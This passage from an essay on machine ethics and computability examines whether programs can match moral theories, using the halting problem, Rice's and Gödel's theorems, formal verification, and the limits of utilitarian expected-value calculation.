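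The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing's work showed that this problem is undecidable. Suppose a program H always solved it correctly. We could then build a program D that takes the code of any program B and uses H to check whether B would stop when given its own code as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When we run D on its own code, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts our assumption, so H cannot exist.

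Englert and colleagues then turn every halting question into a question about an engineer. Take any program B and any input y. The engineer can write controller software that works as follows:

1. It receives a sequence of signals and counts them. Call the number n.
2. It simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B stops within those n steps, it sends the trolley towards the workers.
4. Otherwise it sends the trolley down the empty track.

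If B stops after 5,000 steps, any sequence of 5,000 or more signals causes an accident, and the engineer belongs in custody. If B never stops, no sequence causes one, and she should go free. A robot that judged every engineer correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. The controller always finishes in a number of steps proportional to n, so knowing that the software runs quickly doesn't help the robot.

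The robot fails only when the engineer is innocent. It tries longer and longer sequences of signals, so it will eventually find a fatal sequence if one exists. If the software is safe, the search never ends and the engineer stays in custody forever.

"Release her if and only if the software is safe" is a simple principle, and many moral theories imply it for this case. Any theory that does has an uncomputable extension over a domain that includes all such engineers. Hale was therefore right that exact equivalence is impossible for such a theory on an unlimited domain. (Exact ties between utilities and the consistency of Kantian maxims can raise undecidable questions as well.)

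A theory that judges acts by the available evidence might avoid the result, for example by requiring release once a reasonable inspection has found no fault. Switching to expected value is not enough on its own, because every mathematical truth has probability 1 in standard probability theory, and for someone who has the code, the safety of a safe program is a mathematical truth.

### Less memory, a proof, or no answer

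One reply is that real computers have limited memory. A controller with M bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ states. The robot can mark the starting state, then keep marking every state that some signal leads to from a marked state, until no new states appear. If none of the marked states endangers the workers, the software is safe. This procedure always finishes, so the problem is decidable, but finishing may take far too long. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that one megabit of memory already allows 2^1,000,000 states, and suggest that designers aim for something closer to 2⁸⁰.

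Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this reply works for only one finite machine at a time. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Similarly, no algorithm can tell in general whether a program would be safe at every memory size. This limit matters for systems that might later rewrite themselves or move to larger computers. The robot in the switch tower faces a single controller with a fixed memory, so its problem remains decidable.

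The robot could instead make the engineer prove that her software is safe. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that the law require makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that always finishes. If the rules of proof are sound, the robot will never free a guilty engineer.

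But some innocent engineers will have no proof to offer, because none exists. If every safe program had a proof of its safety, the robot could search through all possible proofs while trying all possible sequences of signals. It would eventually find a proof or a fatal sequence, and so judge every engineer correctly, which is impossible. Demanding a proof therefore makes the robot's task computable only by changing the principle to "release her if she has proved the software safe", or by limiting the domain to engineers who bring either a proof or a fatal sequence.

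Another option is to let the robot answer "don't know". It could then avoid every wrong verdict, but so could a robot that always answered "don't know". A robot that makes no mistakes must abstain in infinitely many cases, since a programmer could fill in finitely many missing answers. Abstaining is useful when the robot can easily pass the question to someone else. Here the engineer stays locked up while the robot abstains, so for her the result is the same as a verdict against her.

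The impossible cases may be rare, and Englert and colleagues admit that they may be artificial. They add that "most" is hard to define for infinitely many programs, because the proportion depends on how one encodes them.

### Whether people do any better

Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about a human guard, but the guard would face serious difficulties too. Suppose that in 1980 the engineer had written software that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and sent a trolley towards the workers if it found one. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Because the theorem is true, the software would have been safe, but nobody could have been sure of that until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994. Until then, a careful guard would have kept an innocent woman in custody.

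People find new methods of proof, and some philosophers infer from this that people are not bound by any algorithm. Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who thought Gödel's work showed that reasoning takes novel forms, which we can't anticipate but can recognise as cogent when we meet them. Even if Lucas is right, occasional new insights don't guarantee that a guard will always reach the right answer.

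Physics gives another reason for doubt. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, under known physics, no physical system can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Quantum computers may be faster, but they compute the same functions. If this holds for a guard's brain, the guard has the same limits as the robot. The claim is an unproven extension of the Church-Turing thesis, and brains could be an exception. But nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem, so the engineer's case gives no reason to prefer a human guard.

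### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, if at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it. A semantic property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Giving an ethical theory's verdicts is such a property, so if at least one program gives them, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it does.

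To see why this covers moral verdicts, suppose that V is computable, and take any program B and input y. Let Q be a program that, given any case, first runs B on y and then outputs V's verdict on the case. Q gives the theory's verdict on every case if B stops, and never gives a verdict if B runs forever. A procedure that could always tell whether a program had the theory's extension would therefore solve the halting problem. If V is not computable, the procedure can simply answer "no" every time, because no program has the theory's extension.

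Writers on AI often cite this result. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the "unverifiability of robot ethics" among the field's impossibility results. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes that students use Rice's theorem to assess marketing claims about content moderation and aligned AI, because the guarantees "can never be total". This is true of a tool meant to judge any program, but the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program gives the right verdict in every case. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, states the limit more carefully, writing that it is possible to decide whether some AI systems comply on some inputs, but not always. Brennan also doubts that the law, at least so far, can fill the gap.

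Fox also points out that Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on what a program outputs and not on how it works. Whether a Turing machine has exactly 100 states, for example, is not a semantic property, and it is easy to check. If being moral depends partly on how a machine reaches its verdicts, or how quickly, the theorem doesn't show that being moral is undecidable, though it may be for other reasons. Hale's claim is only about verdicts, so the theorem applies to it directly.

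### Writing the program and its proof together

Engineers can design a program from the start so that they can prove it correct, rather than inspecting arbitrary programs. Consider a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. Its specification requires the result to be n(n + 1)/2. The programmer states an invariant, a condition that holds at every stage of the loop. Here the invariant is that the total after i additions is i(i + 1)/2. Before any additions, the total and the formula are both zero, so the invariant holds. If it holds after i additions, the program next adds i + 1, and the total becomes (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it still holds. The result is therefore correct for every n, whereas tests could have covered only finitely many values.

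*AxDafny* (2026) uses a similar sum to introduce Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks such annotations automatically. Writing the annotations used to take experts a lot of work, and language models now do part of it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language widely used for mathematical proofs. On a simpler kind of Dafny task, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *P3* (2026) tested a method in which models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 plan a Lean program and its proof together. Its tasks cover the core functions of real software libraries, not whole projects.

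A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. For example, a program that outputs nothing provably never lies, but it is useless as an honest adviser. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that programs can pass verified-coding tests because the specification is too weak. It also reports that on one benchmark, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but correct specifications for only 52.3%. In ethics, the specification would be a formal statement of the theory's verdicts, and philosophers disagree about those far more than programmers disagree about arithmetic.

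*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives an example of a small verifiable procedure, a C program that compares two acts using a table of principles ranked by priority, including protection of life (100), avoiding serious harm (90), truthfulness (50) and privacy (40). The priorities are lexical, as in the ambulance case, so the highest-ranked principle on which the acts differ decides between them. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying violates truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie. Strict rules, such as a ban on discrimination, take precedence over all the priorities. If two acts violate the same principles, the program reports that the table doesn't settle the matter, and a person can then decide. It abstains because its principles don't favor either act, whereas the robot guard would abstain because it could not work out what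 its principle implied.

This program always stops, and its verdicts are easy to check. Its code describes each act by six yes-or-no features, which gives 64 possible descriptions and 4,096 ordered pairs to compare, so it is in effect a compact lookup table. The difficult task is deciding, before the program runs, whether a real conversation counts as manipulation or a real act endangers a life. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a correct proof does not protect against a wrong description. They also consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques, and recommend proving properties of the parts around it, such as its access to tools and memory.

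Melo and colleagues also favour building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. One of their designs adds a filter that judges each output before anyone sees it and replaces an unacceptable output with one the filter is known to approve. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper on enforcing ethical rules while a system runs, takes a related approach. Rice's theorem is no obstacle to a filter, which only has to judge one act at a time. But the filter needs a computable test of whether that act is acceptable. If the test must match a whole ethical theory, the filter is already the procedure Hale was looking for. The filter also fails in a genuine moral dilemma, where there is no acceptable output to substitute.

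### What Gödel's theorem implies

Some researchers write ethical principles as axioms and derive verdicts from them. For example, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes Murakami's axiom system for a utilitarian logic of what several agents ought to do, which later researchers implemented in a theorem prover. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) seems to threaten such projects. It states that a formal system that is consistent, finitely specified and rich enough to include arithmetic contains a statement it can neither prove nor refute (*Gödel Incompleteness and the Black Hole Information Paradox*, 2007).

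An axiomatised ethics only has to settle verdicts, however, not every statement. The statement that Gödel's theorem shows the axioms can't settle might be about numbers alone and have no bearing on how anyone should act. If the axioms prove the correct verdict in every case in the domain, a program can compute those verdicts by listing all possible proofs one by one until it reaches a proof of a verdict on the case at hand.

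The engineer's case shows that this gap can affect moral verdicts. If sound axioms settled whether to release each engineer, the program that lists proofs would give the correct verdict on all of them, which no program can do. So for any sound, finitely specified axioms, some engineer must be released even though the axioms don't imply that she must. Adding an axiom to cover her would still leave some other engineer's case unsettled.

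The theorem applies only to systems that include the arithmetic of whole numbers. Gumbau Mezquita mentions the standard contrast, the elementary theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which Alfred Tarski proved complete and decidable. A simple ethics that only compared sums of well-being for a fixed number of people could be written in that theory, and an algorithm could then settle every question the ethics could express. The theorem also doesn't show that ethics is inconsistent, that ordinary moral questions have no answer, or that people have a special faculty for finding moral truths.

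Baek's essay shows how easily such theorems can be stretched. Baek defines a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine" and concludes from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can tell that a good action is good. But the moral conclusion comes from the definition, and "arbitrary" doesn't describe a special kind of machine. Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for all machines. It doesn't imply that any particular machine can't be analyzed.

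### Passamonti's drone

A more direct argument against moral machines is that they might never finish deliberating. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, describes a military drone that has learned its principles from examples of human conduct. It is on course to strike an airbase when civilians gather beside the target, and it starts to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike, because that was its last decision. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" to determine in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision, and argues from the halting problem that no such machine could do this with certainty. Passamonti concludes that machines of this kind cannot be moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation.

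The halting problem doesn't support this conclusion, because it rules out a checker that works for every program, and the designers need to check only one drone. They can make sure that its program stops by limiting the number of steps. Melo and colleagues note that ordinary neural networks, the usual kind of system that learns from examples, perform a fixed amount of computation for each input and so always stop. A network might never stop if it runs inside a loop that continues until the network signals that it has finished, but the designers can prevent this by limiting the number of times the loop repeats.

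Passamonti also confuses whether the drone will decide with whether anyone can know in advance that it will. A program might reach a decision in every case even though nobody could prove that it would. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze, and nobody has a machine that can check in advance whether they will. If moral agency required a guarantee of a timely decision in every situation, few people would be moral agents.

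The example does show that the default matters. If the drone carries out the strike whenever it runs out of time, civilians may die without any decision about them. Its designers could make it abort instead, so that it always stops with a definite choice. But the limit on steps doesn't guarantee that this choice matches the theory's verdict, since the theory might have required the strike in some cases.

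## Calculating what utilitarianism requires

Act utilitarianism looks like the easiest theory for a machine to match, because its verdicts come from sums. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the acts open to the agent.
2. For each act, list the possible outcomes and give each one a probability and a utility, a number that represents total well-being.
3. Multiply each outcome's probability by its utility.
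4. Add up the products for each act. The sum is the act's expected utility.
5. Permit the act with the largest sum, or every act that ties for the largest, and forbid the rest.

The expected utility of an act a is Σ P(s) × u(s, a), where s ranges over the ways the world might be, P(s) is the probability of s, and u(s, a) is the utility of doing a in s. If the lists of acts and states are finite and the probabilities and utilities are exact fractions, Turing's clerk can carry out every step. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass 2011) starts from this formula and develops a theory of agents for whom thinking itself lowers utility.

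### Expected and actual outcomes

The procedure matches utilitarianism better if rightness depends on expected consequences rather than actual ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice meets a runaway teenager who wants to go home and buys him a bus ticket. The bus crashes and he dies. Suppose that getting home is worth 100 units, a fatal crash is worth −100,000 and has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the alternative, a night in a shelter, is worth 40 for certain. The ticket's expected utility is 99.999 − 1, or about 99, which is more than 40, so the procedure requires Alice to buy it. But if rightness depends on what actually happens, buying the ticket was wrong, because the shelter would have turned out better.

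If the machine had complete and accurate information about the future, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the same five steps would match the actual-outcome theory. No machine has that information, so mismatches like Alice's are inevitable.

Even the expected-value theory is incomplete until someone specifies whose probabilities to use. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Don feeds his little sister rotten meat, not knowing that it could make her sick. The procedure permits this if we enter Don's own probabilities and forbids it if we enter a well-informed observer's.

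The encyclopedia also describes shortening the lists by ignoring any effect that depends on a later coincidence or on another person's voluntary act. If a friend kills her husband with the steak knives you gave her, his death doesn't count as a consequence of your gift. This makes prediction much easier but changes the theory considerably. The revised theory would permit a shopkeeper to sell poison to a customer who has announced a plan to murder someone.

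### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program named after Bentham that carried out a simple version of the calculation. The user described each act, named the people it would affect, and estimated how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each of them and how likely that was. Jeremy scored pleasure as 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each act, it multiplied the two scores for each person and added the products, then displayed the act with the highest total. If several acts tied, it displayed all of them, because the theory counts them as equally correct.

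Suppose a care home can hold a concert or go on an outing. The concert has a small chance of giving three residents a little pleasure, so it scores 3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.6. The outing is somewhat likely to delight one resident (2 × 0.5 = 1) and has a small chance of making another miserable (−2 × 0.2 = −0.4), so it also scores 0.6, and the two acts tie. A carelessly written program could miss the tie, because computers usually store decimals in binary and round them. In the most common format, the concert's total comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and the outing's as 0.6, so the program would forbid the outing. Counting in whole tenths avoids the error.

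Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines could follow utilitarianism at least as well as people, given the same data, because a machine can do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every act on the list. The claim is plausible for the arithmetic, but their program Jeremy used a scale too coarse to match the theory in serious cases. The worst score for any experience was −2, so at a likelihood of 0.8, torturing one person (−2 × 0.8) scored the same as mildly annoying two people (2 × −1 × 0.8).

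The team abandoned utilitarianism for another reason: it could permit killing one person to save five. This is an objection to the theory itself, since a program that permits the killing may match the theory perfectly. Anderson and Anderson (2009) explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that they turned instead to a theory with several duties that can outweigh one another.

### What the numbers have to mean

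Jeremy's users did the hardest part of the calculation themselves, by judging how much pleasure each person would get. A ranking of outcomes is not enough for the calculation. Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. But an even chance of the concert or staying at home has an expected utility of 2 on the first scale, the same as the film, and 50.5 on the second, far more than the film.

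In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to fix the scale by asking about gambles. We give the concert a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. If Ann doesn't mind whether she gets the film for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of staying at home, the film has a utility of 0.7. As long as her preferences are consistent, we can use these numbers to predict her choices between other gambles. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying all her utilities by ten or adding five to them doesn't change the choices they predict.

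The arbitrary unit of utility becomes a problem when we add utilities across people. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones wants someone to do A and Smith wants them not to. If each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, the two acts tie. If we multiply Smith's by ten, which represents Smith's choices equally well, not doing A has the higher total, 10 to 1. Their individual choices don't determine which scale is right. Notes on Bentham from Lander University describe comparison between people as the main problem for his calculus, and according to the encyclopedia, critics have objected to every proposed solution.

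The zero point of the utility scale also matters if an act affects how many people will exist. Adding five to everyone's utility raises the total by five per person, which can make a larger population look better than a smaller one. Total utilitarianism therefore needs a non-arbitrary zero level of well-being.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that designers should count satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, because it seems impossible to define pleasure for arbitrary agents without relying on their preferences. A machine would still have to weigh the strength of Jones's preference against Smith's. Designers could stipulate that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. This is easy to compute, but it gives wrong verdicts if some people feel everything more intensely than others, because it treats everyone as having equally much to gain or lose. Other procedures use only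 each person's ranking of the options, so Arrow's theorem applies to them.

### Ties that no algorithm can detect

Suppose we have solved the problem of measurement and every act has a definite utility. Whether a machine can then find the best act depends on how it receives these utilities.

A machine can compare fractions exactly. To compare a/b with c/d, where b and d are positive, it compares a × d with b × c. *On the Computability of Finding Capacity-Achieving Codes* (Gkekas, Mitsiou and colleagues, 2025), a paper about error-correcting codes, proves the general result that algorithms can add, multiply and compare any two fractions and return the larger.

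But many quantities aren't fractions. If the pleasure of a holiday fades at a steady percentage rate, for example, formulas for the total may involve logarithms. A machine can represent such a number by a program that, given any n, outputs a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the true value. Mathematicians call numbers that have such programs computable real numbers. *Algorithmic homeomorphism of 3-manifolds as a corollary of geometrization* (2015) explains that some of them, including square roots of fractions, have encodings that allow exact comparison. No method can compare all computable real numbers exactly.

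To see why, take any program B and input y, as in the engineer's case. Let β = 1/2ᵗ if B stops at step t when run on y, and β = 0 if B never stops. We can approximate β to within 1/2ⁿ, without knowing whether B ever stops, by running B on y for n steps. If B stops at step t, we output 1/2ᵗ, which equals β. If it is still running after n steps, we output 0, and the error is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

Suppose a nurse can give a patient one of two drugs, the first with a utility of 1 and the second with a utility of 1 + β. If B never stops, the drugs tie and both are permitted, but if B stops, the second drug is better and the first is forbidden. An algorithm that always gave the right verdict on the first drug would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Gkekas and colleagues use a very similar construction to prove that no algorithm can decide equality or order for all computable real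 numbers.

The nurse could avoid this problem by always giving the second drug, which is permitted either way, but a small change to the case rules this out. Let β be 1/2ᵗ if B stops after an even number of steps and −1/2ᵗ if it stops after an odd number, so that either drug might be better. Suppose some algorithm always chose a best drug. We could then write a program B that computes which drug the algorithm would choose in the case built from B's own code. If the algorithm chooses the second drug, B stops after an odd number of steps, which makes the first drug better. If it chooses the first, B stops after an even number, which makes the second better. Either way, the algorithm chooses the worse drug. So no algorithm can always find a best act, even when there are only two options.

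Émile Borel had noticed the difficulty by 1912, long before Turing's work. According to *Computability and analysis* (2012), he called equality the first problem in the theory of computable numbers. The problem arises only with ties. If two utilities differ, increasingly accurate approximations will eventually show which is larger. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) uses this fact to prove that an algorithm can choose the best of finitely many acts if no two have the same value. But if two utilities are equal, a procedure that runs until it finds a difference will never stop.

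A computable procedure can instead find an act that is nearly the best. Given a margin ε, it approximates each act's utility with an error of less than ε/2 and chooses the act with the largest approximation. If it chooses a when the best act is b, then a's approximation is at least as large as b's. Since each approximation is off by less than ε/2, a's true utility is less than ε below b's. *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) describes another method for two numbers x and y, which tests whether x > y − ε and whether y > x − ε at the same time. At least one of these inequalities must be true, so one of the tests will eventually succeed.

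This procedure keeps regret, the value lost by taking its choice instead of the best available one, within a set margin. If the margin is a millionth of the harm of a pinprick, hardly any utilitarian would mind. A machine that makes many decisions can halve the margin each time, so its total regret never exceeds twice the first margin. The procedure's verdicts still differ from the theory's in close cases. It may choose an act that the theory forbids, and it can't reliably report that two acts are equally good. Its choice may also depend on how the programs approximate the numbers, so two encodings of the same case could lead to different acts.

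Approximation does not help if the list of acts is infinite. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) shows that no computable procedure can always choose the most preferred option from an infinite sequence. A machine that has to stop can examine only finitely many options, and an unexamined option might be better. If a designer gives it a finite list instead, it finds only the best act on that list.

### Acts with no expected utility

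So far every act has had an expected utility. Hale mentions an act that has none because its utility follows a Cauchy-Lorentz distribution.

Suppose a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall turns to a random direction on the wall's side and shines a narrow beam. Let X be how many metres the beam hits from the point on the wall nearest the lamp, with right positive and left negative. X has a Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). Half of all beams hit within a metre of the nearest point, but some are so nearly parallel to the wall that about one in 1,600 hits more than a kilometre away. A Cauchy distribution also describes the ratio of two independent bell-curve quantities that both average zero, so it could arise whenever a prediction divides one uncertain quantity by another.

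The distribution has no mean, even though it is symmetric about zero. A mean would be the sum of a positive part and a negative part. The positive part, up to a distance M, is ln(1 + M²)/(2π), which grows without limit as M increases. The negative part grows equally fast in the other direction, so the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

One might try to fix this by ignoring everything beyond some distant cut-off. If we cut at −a and a, the two parts cancel and the mean is 0. If we cut at −a and 2a, what remains is

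(1/2π) × ln((1 + 4a²)/(1 + a²)).

As a grows, this approaches ln(4)/(2π), or about 0.22. Cutting at −a and 23a gives almost 1, and other ratios can give any mean. If the alternative is an act worth 0.1 for certain, utilitarianism forbids the gamble under the first cut-off and requires it under the second. Both cut-offs can be as far from zero as we like.

Simulating an act many times and averaging the results, as engineers often do to estimate an expected value, doesn't help either when the act's value follows a Cauchy distribution. A distribution is completely determined by its characteristic function, which is the average of e^(itX) for each number t, where X is a draw from the distribution. For the Cauchy distribution it is e^(−|t|). The characteristic function of a sum of n independent draws is the product of the draws' characteristic functions, and dividing the sum by n replaces t with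 t/n. The average of n draws therefore has the characteristic function (e^(−|t|/n))ⁿ = e^(−|t|), the same as a single draw. This means the average of a million simulations is no more informative than one simulation, and still has a 50% chance of being further than 1 from zero.

Expected-value utilitarianism gives no verdict between the Cauchy gamble and a guaranteed 0.1. A machine that uses a cut-off to choose between them adds a verdict the theory lacks, but doesn't contradict the theory. Other repairs are worse. If a programmer replaces the mean with the median, the machine will ignore a 40% chance of killing someone, because the median outcome is that nobody dies.

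The spirit of utilitarianism sometimes clearly favors one act even when neither act has an expected utility. Suppose one act has utility X and another has utility X + 1 in every outcome, where X has no expected value. The second act is obviously better. A program can establish this by subtracting the first act's utility from the second's in each outcome, then taking the expected value of the difference, which is 1. This rule agrees with the original procedure whenever both expected values exist, so it fills some gaps without changing any existing verdicts.

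### St Petersburg and Pasadena

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each n contributes 1 to the expected utility, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite. A comment under the forum post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* gives a version with lifespans, in which you have a 1/2ⁿ chance of living for 2ⁿ years. Your life expectancy would be infinite, even though you would certainly die eventually.

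Assigning this game infinite value leads to absurd verdicts, although that can seem to be an option here, unlike with the Cauchy gamble. The game would tie with a version that yields one more unit in every outcome. It would also tie with a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it. A hospital's computer that assigned each treatment even that small a chance of such a lifespan would therefore rate all treatments equally.

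In Harris Nover and Alan Hájek's Pasadena game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The contributions to the expected utility are therefore 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they approach ln 2, or about 0.69. If we instead alternate one positive contribution with two negative ones, the sum approaches half of that, about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. The possible outcomes have no morally correct order, so the game has no expected utility. A program that adds the contributions in the order listed might not reveal this problem, because it will settle on a normal-looking number. If the alternative is worth 0.5 for certain, the program will favor the game when given the first order and the alternative when given the second.

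The problem can arise even if nobody offers the machine such a game. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment works and gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. Theoretical models of general AI use such agents. If the size of the agent's utilities is always at least the value of some computable function with no upper limit, the expected utility of every untested action is undefined.

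The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs for a given input. B grows faster than any computable function, because otherwise we could write a program that was among the first j but output more than B(j). The agent's probabilities have to stay above some positive computable function, so they can't shrink as fast as B grows. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute 1 or more, in absolute value, to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities for this kind of agent if and only if it is bounded.

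### Limits on utility and probability

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, finds the same problem for whole policies and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest fix. Bounding utility also solves the Cauchy, St Petersburg and Pasadena cases, because an average of numbers between fixed limits always exists.

How much a bound changes the theory depends on the bound's form. With a hard cap, utility stops increasing at some level. In the lifespan version of the St Petersburg game, a cap of 2³⁰ years (about a billion) gives an expected utility of 31 years, because each of the first 30 outcomes contributes 1 and the rest together contribute 1 more. Someone choosing between the gamble and 50 certain years should then take the 50 years. But the cap also gives two billion certain years the same utility as three billion, so it changes verdicts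 even when there is no uncertainty.

A smooth bound avoids this. Suppose saving W lives has a utility of W/(W + 1,000), which increases with W but never reaches 1. When outcomes are certain, the machine always saves as many people as possible, exactly as utilitarianism requires. But its verdicts on gambles can differ. An even chance of saving 3,000 people has an expected utility of 0.375, while saving 1,000 for certain has a utility of 0.5, so the machine saves the 1,000, although the gamble would save 1,500 on average. When the numbers are small compared with 1,000, the curve is almost straight and the difference nearly disappears. For example, the machine chooses an even chance of saving three people over saving one for certain, as a utilitarian would.

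A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual outcomes can accept the smooth bound as a decision procedure, because it ranks those outcomes correctly. But someone who thinks rightness consists in maximising expected total well-being has to treat the changed verdicts on gambles as errors. If W includes the well-being of everyone who ever lives, verdicts on gambles today can also depend, oddly, on how well off people were in ancient Egypt.

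Truncation does not change utilities, but it ignores outcomes with very small probabilities. If the machine ignores everything less likely than one in a billion, the St Petersburg lifespan is worth 29 years. But the verdicts depend on how the machine divides up its decisions. Suppose it makes eight billion separate decisions, each of which exposes a different person to a one-in-two-billion risk of death. It ignores every risk, yet we should expect four deaths. If it treated all the exposures as a single act, the chance that somebody dies would be about 98%, so it would have to count the risk.

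De Blanc also suggests considering fewer hypotheses. Many real programs do this without anyone intending it. A program whose input form has room for only ten outcomes, each with a finite utility, always produces an expected utility, because its designer has already excluded any others. Its verdicts match the theory's only if the excluded outcomes would not have changed the comparison.

### Infinite populations

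The problems so far concern infinitely many possible outcomes, but a single outcome can also contain infinitely many people. Suppose that civilisation never ends, and write the well-being of successive generations as an infinite list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with each number between 0 and 1. A policy that gives every generation 1 is obviously better than one that gives every generation 0.5. But both totals are infinite, so step 5 of the procedure can't distinguish the two policies.

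Perhaps we could compare such lists without adding them up. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, considers rankings that meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the ranking compares every pair of lists.
- **Transitivity:** if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- **Impartiality:** exchanging the well-being of any two generations makes a list neither better nor worse.
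- **Pareto:** if every generation is better off in one list than in another, the first list is better.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. But his proof used the Axiom of Choice, which lets mathematicians assume that they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets, even without a rule for picking. Zame showed that the weaker axioms that suffice for almost all of economics and classical analysis aren't enough to prove that such a ranking exists. And even with the Axiom of Choice, nobody can define a ranking and prove that it meets all four conditions.

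Lauwers (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* for lists that contain only zeros and ones. If a ranking of these lists is impartial and counts any change that benefits infinitely many generations and harms none as an improvement, it is either incomplete or has no explicit description. Complete rankings of this kind can be proved to exist, but the proofs don't identify one.

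Zame also claimed that every impartial ranking strictly orders almost no pairs of lists. In a forthcoming correction under the same title, Greinecker and Nielsen refute this with a ranking that meets the conditions and strictly orders almost all pairs. They confirm that the results about the Axiom of Choice and explicit definitions are correct.

The theorems cover all infinite lists, most of which have no finite description, so they don't apply directly to machines. A machine could only receive lists that some program generates. We can number those programs and use the numbering to extend an incomplete ranking one pair at a time, without the Axiom of Choice. But the halting problem can still make the ranking uncomputable. Consider a list of zeros, and another list in which generation t gets 1 if program B stops at step t and 0 otherwise. If helping one generation without harming any other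 is always an improvement, the second list is better exactly when B stops. No algorithm can decide this for every B, so no ranking that respects this stronger Pareto condition is computable over all such lists.

One repair is to give up completeness. The overtaking rule, one of several that Zame gives, adds up the differences between two lists generation by generation. The first list is better if its running lead eventually stays above some positive amount. The rule ranks 1, 1, 1, … above 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … because the lead keeps growing. If two lists differ for only finitely many generations, the rule gives the ordinary utilitarian verdict. It doesn't rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, … because the lead keeps returning to zero. A program can apply the rule exactly to lists of fractions that eventually repeat a pattern.

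The result is still recognisably utilitarian, with gaps where a machine must abstain or permit both acts. But its verdicts depend on the order of the list, as the Pasadena sum did. The rule prefers 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …, although both lists contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so we could rearrange either into the other. Generations have a natural order in time, but infinitely many people spread across space might have none.

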